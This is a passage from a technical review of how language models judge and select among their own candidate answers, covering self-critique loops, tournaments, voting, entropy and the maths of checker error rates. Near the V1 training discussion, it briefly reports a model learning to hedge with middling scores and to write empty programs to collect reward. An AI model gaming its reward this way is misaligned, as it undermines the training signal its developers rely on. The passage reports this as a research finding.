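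A program can check each of these exactly, so the researchers also measured how often at least one of 15 separate attempts was right and how accurate GPT-4's verdicts were.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique loop | Coverage, 15 attempts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
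| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

Graph colouring is the clearest failure. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded good solutions and replaced them with worse ones. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76% of the time, because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans.

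The drops on Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld are only two and four puzzles out of 100, so they matter less than the error rates. The verdicts on Game of 24 were quite informative, but the researchers measured them on easier puzzles than those they used for the loop. The loop helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted most valid plans and rejected most faulty ones.

A harsh checker does more harm in a loop of this kind than in best-of-N. When GPT-4 rejects a correct colouring in the loop, it must write another. In best-of-N, the checker ranks a fixed set of candidates, so it can score all of them low and still choose well if the right ones score highest. Ranking would not have helped with graph colouring, though, because GPT-4 accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

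#### Later models and better instructions

Models from about a year later did far better. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, ran a similar loop at Google DeepMind with models from October 2024. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the loop used the majority verdict of five separate checks. With a perfect checker, the same loop reached 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

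The model now very rarely rejected correct plans, and its usual error was accepting faulty ones. Accuracy improved even on Mystery Blocksworld, from 22.3% to 37.8%, about as high as with a perfect checker.

Better models were part of the reason, but the checking prompt also mattered. The prompt's instructions were to go through the plan one action at a time, look up what the action requires, confirm that those conditions hold, and write out the resulting position. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in turn, using 1,000 somewhat larger problems. The full instructions, without worked examples of checking, raised accuracy from 55.7% with no checking to 79.5%. Accuracy was 64.0% when the prompt left out the action definitions and the three-step procedure but included an instruction to verify every action. It was only 57.5% when the prompt contained only a request for a careful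 evaluation with reasoning.

So the same model could look like a good checker or a useless one, depending on whether the prompt made it work through the check. Some of the earlier negative results may reflect weak instructions as well as weak models. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and prompts, and Bohnet and colleagues gave their model 16 worked examples of planning.

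### How much of the headroom a model recovers

By early 2026 the leading models could clearly judge some of their own work. Whether they could find their best answer is a separate matter, and the useful measure for that is *headroom recovered*:

headroom recovered = (accuracy after selection − single-draw accuracy) / (coverage − single-draw accuracy)

A checker that picks at random scores 0%, and one that picks a right answer whenever there is one scores 100%. Unlike the relative gap, this measure does not penalise the checker for questions on which every candidate is wrong.

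Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports results on 86 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers and therefore easy to grade. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered each problem eight times. At least one answer was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the one the model selected using its own judgement was right on only 41.9%. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the headroom, and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%.

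The single-draw accuracy follows from those three numbers. If it is s, then

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36

which gives s ≈ 34.7%. A single answer from GPT-5.4-mini was therefore right about 35% of the time. Selection raised that to 42%, and a perfect checker would have raised it to 55%.

With selection, the model gets about six more of the 86 problems right than with a single draw. Selection still falls far short of coverage, because on 11 further problems the model wrote a right answer and then submitted a wrong one. The benefit of using the method is the rise from 35% with a single draw to 42% with selection, but the model's skill as a checker is better judged by comparing that 42% with the 55% coverage. The remaining 39 problems don't measure that skill, since the checker had no right answer to find.

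Jain argues that the cliff, the drop from coverage to self-selection, widens as models improve, because the stronger of the two generators had the larger drop in percentage points. Two models are weak evidence for a trend. The drop can also grow because selection has more room to improve accuracy, even while the checker recovers a larger share of the possible improvement.

The study also tested other models as checkers. On the 86 problems, a stronger model from a different family did 3.5 points better than self-selection, a difference of three problems, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse, a difference of two. Jain concludes that an outside checker helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. This fits what Song and colleagues found on much larger question sets, but these five problems are too few to establish it alone. Majority voting did not eliminate the drop either, on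 problems where the eight answers tended to differ from one another.

Selection can fail even when one of the candidates is correct. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) distinguishes two such failures in programming tasks where the model writes its own tests, runs every candidate program on them, and uses the results to choose one. In the first, a correct program and a wrong one get identical results, so the tests can't distinguish them. In the second, the results differ, but the rule for combining them still picks a wrong program, for example because it gives too much weight to a bad test. The first failure calls for better tests, and the second for a better way of combining their results.

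### Measurements from late 2026

An agent's work gives a checker more evidence than an AIME solution, which offers little beyond the reasoning itself. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. Each model made 32 attempts at each task. A checker then read the full log of every attempt, with the commands and their output but without the agent's private reasoning, and scored it from 0 to 1. The checker was told to rely on evidence in the log and not to trust the agent's claims of success.

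The table lists their results and Jain's for models judging their own attempts. "TBLite" is a set of 100 such tasks, and "TB2.1" is a harder set of 89. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the others in the row.

| Model judging itself | Task | Candidates | One draw | After selection | Coverage | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | AIME | 8 | ~35% | 42% | 55% | 36% |
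| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 32 | 42% | 54% | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TB2.1 | 32 | 22% | 36% | 56% | 41% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 32 | 55% | ~62% | 84% | 23% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 32 | 73% | ~87% | 92% | 74% |

GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model and one of the strongest with downloadable weights, cut its failure rate on TBLite from 27% to 13%. On the harder set, it recovered 52% of the headroom. The two small models could often complete a task given enough attempts, but they were much worse at telling which attempt had worked.

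In one task, which required registering a model with the MLflow software, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of its 32 attempts. It then scored 31 of the 32 as successes, so using its scores to choose an attempt was little better than picking at random. GLM-5.2 read the same 32 logs and identified the successful attempt.

Model size explains more of these results than any special difficulty models have in recognising their own mistakes. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 recovered a larger share of the headroom from its own attempts (74%) than from Qwen3.5-9B's (53%). On TB2.1, it recovered a smaller share from its own attempts (52%) than from Qwen3.5-9B's (65%). The TBLite result would be hard to explain if models were generally unable to recognise their own errors.

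Models that check their own answers can do worse than majority voting. Voting needs no further model calls once the answers exist, so a checker is only worth running if it beats the vote. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, small open models each gave four answers to mathematics and science problems and then judged their own answers. On all three question sets, this was 2.2 to 3.3 points worse than taking the most common answer. When a stronger model judged the answers with the same prompt, it beat the vote by 3.5 to 5.9 points.

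The small models judged their own solutions sound about ten times as often as the stronger checker did. The checker had helped vet some of the test problems, but it also beat the vote on problems it had not helped vet.

Selecting answers by a model's verdicts can be less accurate than taking a majority vote, even when the verdicts are informative, because the votes are informative too. Suppose an answer with three votes out of four is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). These odds differ by a factor of 12, so overruling the majority is justified only if the checker's evidence for the minority answer is at least 12 times as likely when that answer is right as when it is wrong. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance is only 4.5 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong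 one. Selecting answers with this checker would be much more accurate than choosing at random, but overruling a three-to-one vote whenever it accepts the minority answer would lower accuracy.

Small models still have this weakness. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six recent models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, and a simple self-check improved none of them. Recent models get most such problems right, so there may have been few errors to catch and many right answers that the check could change to wrong ones.

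*When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, reduces how much a model gains from checking its own answers. *Beyond Solving*, a version of the same study, compares 37 models, some base and some post-trained, on nine sets of problems.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well a model judges whether an answer is acceptable with how well it lists the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one kind of problem, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus scored 0.08 lower. Both models also had a large gap between the two scores on code. With reasoning switched on, the gap closed wherever the model could work out the answers by applying an explicit rule.

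## Ways of asking a model to judge its candidates

In Bohnet and colleagues' planning experiments, the same model checked well or badly depending on its instructions. The form of the question matters too. A model can score each candidate alone, compare candidates in pairs, or choose from the whole set at once. Software can also pick a winner without asking the model to judge, by counting matching answers or by using the token probabilities from when the model wrote the candidates. The table shows how many model calls each method needs to choose among 16 existing candidates.

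| Method | What the model sees in each call | What it returns | Calls for 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "correct" | One candidate | One token | 16, very short |
| Critique with a score | One candidate | Reasoning and a number | 16, long |
| Choice from the full set | All 16 | One choice | 1 |
| Comparison, every pair | Two candidates | A preference | 120 |
| Comparison, knockout | Two candidates | A preference | 15 |
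| Majority vote | – | – | 0 |
| Entropy of the tokens | – | – | 0 |

### Scoring one candidate at a time

The check that takes the least compute scores each candidate by the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct", as in one of Song and colleagues' filters, and selects the candidate with the highest probability. The model cannot work through the solution first, and some providers do not reveal token probabilities. The probabilities can also cluster near 1. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a method that judges videos of robots by the probability of "true", which tended to reach 1.0 almost at once, even when the robot went on to fail.

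Asking for a written critique gives the model room to reason before it gives a score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to trace a program through test cases, explain its reasoning, and then rate the program from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust). The program with the highest rating is selected. This takes one call per candidate, but each call can be long. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on AIME problems, a single check produced about 13,000 tokens.

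Ratings tend to tie at the top. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its own 16 solutions a score of 10 out of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct. On another, it gave the only correct solution an 8 and a wrong one a 10. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that 67% of pairs of responses received identical scores, and that the top-scoring response tied with at least one other 99% of the time. In a tie, the scores reduce the number of candidates, but another method has to choose among those that remain.

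Token probabilities can break some of these ties. Suppose a model scoring out of 5 gives one candidate a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another 60% and 40%. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.9 and 4.6. Kwok and colleagues use these averages as the scores. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same two attempts at speeding up a database query 100 times. Only one attempt had properly confirmed that the faster query gave the same results. Ordinary scores out of 5 favoured that attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking the ties by coin toss would have picked it about 56 times. The averaged scores never tied and favoured it 69 times, or 77 times on a 20-point scale.

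The typical benefit was smaller than in that illustrative pair. Over a larger sample of attempts at command-line tasks, a finer scale raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. It also helped to split the question into separate scores for meeting the specification, producing the right output and showing no errors. Each score was right on 75% to 76% of pairs, and their average was right on 78.3%.

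### A case with four candidates

In this invented example, a model answers the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?" four times. A checker then scores each solution separately.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 + 16 | 41 | 9 |
| B | 25 + 16 − 8 | 33 | 9 |
| C | 25 + 16 − 4 | 37 | 9 |
| D | 25 + 17 − 8 | 34 | 9 |

B is right. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and the 8 multiples of 12 are in both groups. All four solutions look plausible, so they all get a 9. A majority vote also ties because the four answers differ.

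Comparing every pair takes six calls, three of which involve B:

- **B against A:** they differ only on whether to subtract anything. The number 12 is in both groups, so A counted it twice.
- **B against C:** they differ only on how many numbers to subtract. C subtracted the multiples of 24, which leaves out 12.
- **B against D:** they differ only on how many multiples of 6 there are. The seventeenth is 102, which is too large.

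B wins all three of its comparisons. The other three comparisons are between wrong answers, and their results can't change the winner because no other candidate can win more than two.

Comparing candidates works here partly because the checker does not need a consistent scale. When candidates are scored in separate requests, a 9 in one may not mean the same as a 9 in another. Differences between candidates also show the checker where a mistake might be. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often overlook mistakes but can identify them when told where they are. If two candidates contain the same mistake, comparing them does not help locate it.

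On 500 pairs of solutions in *OpenDeepThink* (2026), the model picked the better solution 86% of the time when it compared the two, and 59% of the time when it scored each one separately. When scoring separately, it accepted most of the correct solutions but also many of the wrong ones.

### Running a tournament

Comparing every pair takes much more computation as candidates are added, since N candidates form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 candidates and 19,900 for 200. A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 matches, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best candidate. If only one of eight candidates is correct and it has an 85% chance of winning each match, its chance of winning all three rounds is 0.85³, or about 61%.

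The order of the two candidates can also affect the verdict. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) reports that when GPT-5-mini compared solutions by GPT-5.2, it chose the one shown first only 32% to 36% of the time. Asking in both orders shows which verdicts depend on position, but doubles the number of calls.

Singh and colleagues designed a tournament that falls between a knockout and a full set of comparisons. In each match, the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10. Every candidate first plays at least two matches, and later rounds pair candidates with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. A candidate's standing is its weighted share of wins:

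standing = (sum of weight × result) / (sum of weights)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. A candidate that wins one match 9–3 and loses another 7–8 has weights of 6/9 and 1/9, so its standing is 6/7, or 0.86. If both matches counted equally, its standing would be 0.5.

In these tests, each model judged its own candidates. With 16 candidates per problem on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tournament raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 66.1% with separate scores to 73.3%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 39.4% to 46.1%. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition run by Harvard and MIT students, the two models gained 10.0 and 6.7 points, respectively. A tournament can use more calls than scoring, so the researchers also gave both methods 64 calls per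 problem, including the calls that generated candidates. Averaged over the programming sets, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45% with the tournament and 33% with scoring.

The method also worked on real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them using only the bug description and the code changes. Submitting the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, scoring the fixes solved 28.3%, and comparing them in a tournament solved 33.3%. For one bug, two fixes added the same line of code, but one of them failed to indent the line below it. The model chose the faulty fix when scoring and the working one when comparing.

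Comparing candidates led the model to a different mistake on another fault. It chose an elaborate change to two files, which broke something else, over a short fix that worked. Singh and colleagues suggest it did so because the longer change looked more thorough.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them at the same time. They used tests to determine which programs were correct. The model rated each program from 0 to 1 and was rewarded only for ratings of at least 0.8 for a correct program or at most 0.2 for a wrong one. Without that rule, it learned to hedge by giving every program a middling score. It could also earn rewards by writing empty programs that were easy to reject, so they trained it only on pairs with at least one correct program.

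On LiveCodeBench-v5, another programming set, the trained model reached 53.9% with tournament selection, compared with 47.4% for a version trained to score programs separately. On the three programming sets, learning to compare also improved the model's programs before any selection, by 2.7 to 8.7 points over ordinary training. The later conference version of *V1* adds tests on command-line agents and medical questions, and reports that most of the benefit remains when the checker is smaller than the generator.

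### Counting matching answers

Majority voting, which researchers also call self-consistency, works well when correct solutions converge on one answer and mistakes scatter across many.

Voting uses so little computation that it is hard to beat with the same amount. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered mathematics problems and a version trained to write critiques checked the answers. Including the computation for the critiques, checking needed eight times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy. Beating the best voting result by 3.8% took 128 times as much. Calling the checker only when the candidates disagree saves computation. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, a check on a grade-school mathematics problem used about 4,000 tokens, but so many problems had unanimous answers that the average per problem was about 1,000.

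Voting fails when the right answer is less common than some wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among hundreds of its answers would almost always be wrong, making it less accurate than a single answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting did harm on most of 198 graduate-level science questions, 56.6% for one family of small models and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy did not necessarily fall, because voting can help a lot on questions where the right answer is the most common one.

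Voting also fails when answers can't be matched. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, and the five proposals for freeing disk space had no matching answers to count. Voting on a chess move is possible, but several moves may be good.

### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du tested whether comparisons could beat the vote. They ran a knockout tournament among eight candidates, with five differently prompted checkers voting on each match. One checker might look for logical errors and another for gaps in subject knowledge. Each checker judged each pair twice, once in each order, so the seven matches took 70 calls.

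Smaller models judged the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini judged those from GPT-5.2. The table also shows a simpler knockout in which the same checker answered "which solution is better?" five times per match. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the chess task is to complete a move legally.

| Generator | Task | Majority vote | General comparison | Comparison by aspect |
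|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AIME | 96.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HMMT | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 48.0% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chess | 99.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME | 66.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | HMMT | 26.9% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | HLE | 12.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chess | 52.7% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general comparison did worse than the vote on all four tasks. One likely reason is that the vote uses eight answers from a strong model, while the comparison uses a weaker model's judgments. Pairwise comparison alone is therefore not enough to beat voting.

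Comparison by aspect did better than the vote in every row except Gemini's chess, where it got one fewer of the 300 problems right. Its lead on Gemini's AIME problems was two out of 150, which could be chance. With Gemini, the vote was already nearly perfect on both tasks, and the gains with GPT-5.2 were much larger. Guan and Du think the variety of aspects helps because five answers to the same general question tend to repeat the same mistakes.

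The method also beat the vote when Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each judged their own answers. It did so for both models on all five tasks, the fifth being to choose good chess moves. GPT-5-mini's score on AIME rose from 53.3% to 64.7%.

A model can choose one candidate from the full set in a single call, but results with this format are mixed. Jiang and colleagues used it and found that models chose among their own answers little better than at random. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), models trained to judge several options together were right 41.6% of the time on one selection task, while models trained to score options separately were right 62.6% of the time. Part of the gap may come from sensitivity to the order of the options. When the task was to choose the right software tool, judging the options together was slightly more accurate, at 93.4% against 91.1%.

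### Using the generator's own uncertainty

A model's token probabilities also give some information about its answers without any further calls. If nearly all the probability falls on one token, the model is confident about what comes next. If it is spread over many tokens, the model is uncertain. *Entropy* measures that spread:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over every possible next token, and p is that token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split gives about 0.08 bits.

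Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, used entropy to choose among candidates from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They took the median entropy over the last part of each candidate, where the answer usually is, and submitted the one with the lowest value.

| Task | One answer | Majority vote | Lowest entropy |
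|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% |
| Programming | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% |

Entropy was much worse than voting on AIME, where voting was very effective, and somewhat better on the other tasks. All these gains are small compared with coverage, which was 52% on HMMT 2026 and 79% on the science questions with 32 candidates.

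Low entropy shows that the model was confident, but a confident response can still be wrong or leave out something important. On difficult health questions, where doctors' checklists defined a good response, choosing the lowest-entropy response was slightly worse than choosing one at random.

### More candidates and more checks

Zhao and colleagues had the model judge each of 200 candidates 50 times, then settle near-ties by comparing each pair 100 times. They also measured how accuracy changed with the number of candidates and the number of checks. The table shows how many questions Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly.

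| Question set | One answer | Vote of 200 | Averaged verdicts | Verdicts, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, selecting an answer by 50 verdicts per candidate did slightly worse than choosing the most common answer by voting. The top three candidates had average scores of nearly 90%, so the verdicts hardly separated them, and the whole advantage over voting came from the comparisons. On the reasoning questions, the verdicts alone did much better than voting. Each result comes from a single run because the experiment was expensive to repeat.

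Accuracy improved most when candidates and checks increased together. On the harder questions that had at least one right candidate, the checker picked a right one more often as the pool grew, even though a larger pool also contains more wrong answers that might fool it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to recognise. Voting stopped improving much earlier. On AIME, a vote among 10,000 answers was no more accurate than a vote among 50. Extra checks also have a limit, because averaging removes random variation in the verdicts but not a mistake that the checker makes every time.

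The full loop needs about 200 × 50 × 13,000 = 130 million tokens for one AIME question, or roughly $650 at the price the researchers used. Running ten preliminary checks per candidate and discarding the weakest candidates reduces that to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduces it to $12, but most of the advantage on mathematics disappears. With Flash, the loop got 456 of the MATH questions and 119 of the LiveBench Math questions right, about the same as voting.

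### Turning criticism into new candidates

Better selection cannot help if every candidate is wrong. When Guan and Du had GPT-5.2 attempt each HMMT problem 16 times, 57% of the problems had no correct candidate. The tournament chose a wrong candidate over a correct one on only 1.1% of the problems.

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, used the checker's criticisms to write more candidates. Their method has five steps:

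1. The model lists what a correct answer must satisfy, before seeing any candidate.
2. It judges whether each candidate meets, violates or leaves unclear each requirement, and picks a provisional winner.
3. If every candidate scores poorly or too many judgements are unclear, it writes three more: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a fresh solution by a different approach.
4. Software discards new candidates that are duplicates or fail basic checks, such as the public tests for a program.
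5. The model chooses between the provisional winner and the remaining new candidates.

The method was tested on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, starting with five candidates for each. With Gemma 4 31B, all five were wrong on 117 problems, and the method found a correct solution to 18 of them (15%). With Qwen3-32B, all five were wrong on 215 problems, and the method solved 7 of them (3%).

Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 87.6% with selection alone to 88.9% for Gemma and from 78.6% to 79.5% for Qwen. On another 18 problems, Gemma submitted a wrong answer even though one of the original five was right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting such gains and losses separately, as "rescues" and "regressions", because a single accuracy figure hides both. Across eight sets of questions and both models, Tomihari and Ichikawa's method beat selection alone in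 9 of 16 cases, tied in 4 and did worse in 3.

It is also unclear how much the criticism contributed. In the main comparison, the new method gets up to three extra candidates while selection has only the original five to choose from, so some of the 18 rescues might have come from drawing three more ordinary samples. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested two older ways of rewriting answers after criticism, Self-Refine and Reflexion, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both did worse than repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

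## How much selection lowers the failure rate

With a perfect checker, the loop fails only when all N candidates are wrong. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, that happens with probability (1 − p)^N. A model that is right 70% of the time would fail on 30% of tasks with one candidate, 9% with two and 2.7% with three.

A real checker accepts a right candidate with probability t (the true acceptance rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false acceptance rate). Suppose that the software draws candidates one at a time, submits the first one the checker accepts, and gives up after N rejections. Each draw has three possible results:

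- The candidate is right and the checker accepts it, with probability a = tp.
- The candidate is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability f(1 − p).
- The checker rejects the candidate, with probability 1 − s, where s = tp + f(1 − p).

The loop submits a right answer on draw k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 candidates and the next one is both right and accepted. The probability of that is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up for draws 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

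success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the probability that an accepted candidate is right, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the checker accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. As the loop draws more candidates, its success rate therefore approaches a/s but cannot exceed it, so a/s is the precision ceiling.

The formula also holds if the software draws all N candidates at once and submits a random one of those accepted. Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* by putting the candidates in a random order, since choosing an accepted candidate at random is the same as taking the first accepted one in that order. Drawing one at a time takes less compute because the loop can stop early. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loop needs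 1/s draws on average when N has no limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. The share of candidates that are both right and accepted is a = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the share accepted overall is s = 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore a/s = 0.63/0.69, or 91.3%.

| Candidates | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Total failure |
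|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 9.6% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| No limit | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |

With only one candidate, checking raises the failure rate from 30% to 37%, because the checker sometimes rejects a right answer and there is no other to submit. Two candidates bring the failure rate below 30%, and three bring it close to its minimum of about 9%.

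The share of wrong answers rises slightly as N grows, from 6% to 8.7%, because extra draws only replace missing answers with submitted ones, and 8.7% of submitted answers are wrong. Emadi (2026) makes the general point in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that raising the limit on draws never makes a wrong submission less likely.

If a wrong answer is no worse than a missing one, the software should submit a candidate even when the checker rejects them all. In the example, 23% of rejected candidates are right, so this raises the success rate from 63% to 70% with one candidate and from 82.5% to 84.7% with two. Mukherjee and colleagues analyse loops of this kind.

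The loss from checking a single candidate also occurs in practice. Iyengar analysed a software agent's attempts to fix 492 real faults from SWE-bench Verified, along with a checker's estimate of the probability that each fix worked. Submitting one unchecked attempt resolved 32.5% of the faults. Submitting it only if the checker's estimate was at least 50% resolved 25.1%. The checker therefore accepted about 77% of the working fixes (25.1/32.5).

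### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For an accepted candidate,

odds of being right = p/(1 − p) × t/f

This is Bayes' rule. In the example, the odds start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. The checker multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which gives 10.5 to 1, or a probability of 91.3%.

The next table keeps p at 70% and t at 90%, and varies the false acceptance rate.

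| False acceptance rate | Odds multiplied by | Success with 3 candidates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 18 | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 69.9% | 70.0% |

Halving the false acceptance rate from 20% to 10% lowers the failure rate that remains, however many candidates are generated, from 8.7% to 4.5%. Raising the true acceptance rate from 90% to 100% instead would lower it only to 7.9%. With enough candidates, catching wrong answers therefore matters much more than never rejecting right ones.

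A checker that accepts 45% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones has the same ceiling as one that accepts 90% and 20%, because the ratio is 4.5 in both cases. The first checker needs about 2.9 draws per acceptance, while the second needs about 1.4. If a checker accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, as GPT-4 did on Stechly and colleagues' graph-colouring puzzles, the multiplier is below 1 and the ceiling is lower than single-draw accuracy.

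Hou (2026) measured the effect of checker errors in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. A model with one billion parameters answered each of 512 grade-school mathematics problems 32 times. A program checked each answer against the answer key, and Hou then reversed a random share of its verdicts. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time.

| Verdicts reversed | Accuracy with 32 candidates |
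|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

When one verdict in ten was wrong, selection lost 43% of the possible gain. A majority vote scored 45.5%, well above the checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed. A checker that checked only for the required format scored 21.3%, about the same as no selection. Its verdicts were consistent but almost unrelated to which answers were right.

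The ceiling can also keep a weak model from matching a strong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the checker. They used a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap.

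The false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the errors it has to judge. When Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval samples, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A rate measured on one model's answers can therefore be badly wrong for another's. A GPT-4o program that passes is still more likely to be right than a Vicuna-7B program that passes, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs.

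### Taking the highest score

Many loops submit the highest-scoring candidate, so their failure rate depends on how often the highest-scoring candidates are right. In this invented example, two checkers score candidates as low, medium or high, and the model is again right 70% of the time.

| Score | Right candidates, both checkers | Wrong candidates, checker A | Wrong candidates, checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
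| High | 40% | 2% | 15% |
| Medium | 50% | 18% | 5% |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 80% |

If the software accepts any candidate scored medium or high, the two checkers perform equally well, because both accept 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example. If it submits the highest-scoring candidate instead, checker A does better. With checker A, 97.9% of candidates in the high group are right (0.28 out of 0.286), and the success rate approaches that figure as N grows. With checker B, only 86.2% of the high group are right, which is lower than the 91.3% ceiling for choosing any accepted candidate.

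Checker B also does worse with many candidates than with a few. Success rises from 70% with one candidate to 87.5% with four, then falls towards 86.2% as more are added. With four candidates, the top score is sometimes only medium, and 96% of the candidates B scores as medium are right. With a hundred, some candidate almost always scores high, and high-scoring candidates are right less often than medium-scoring ones.

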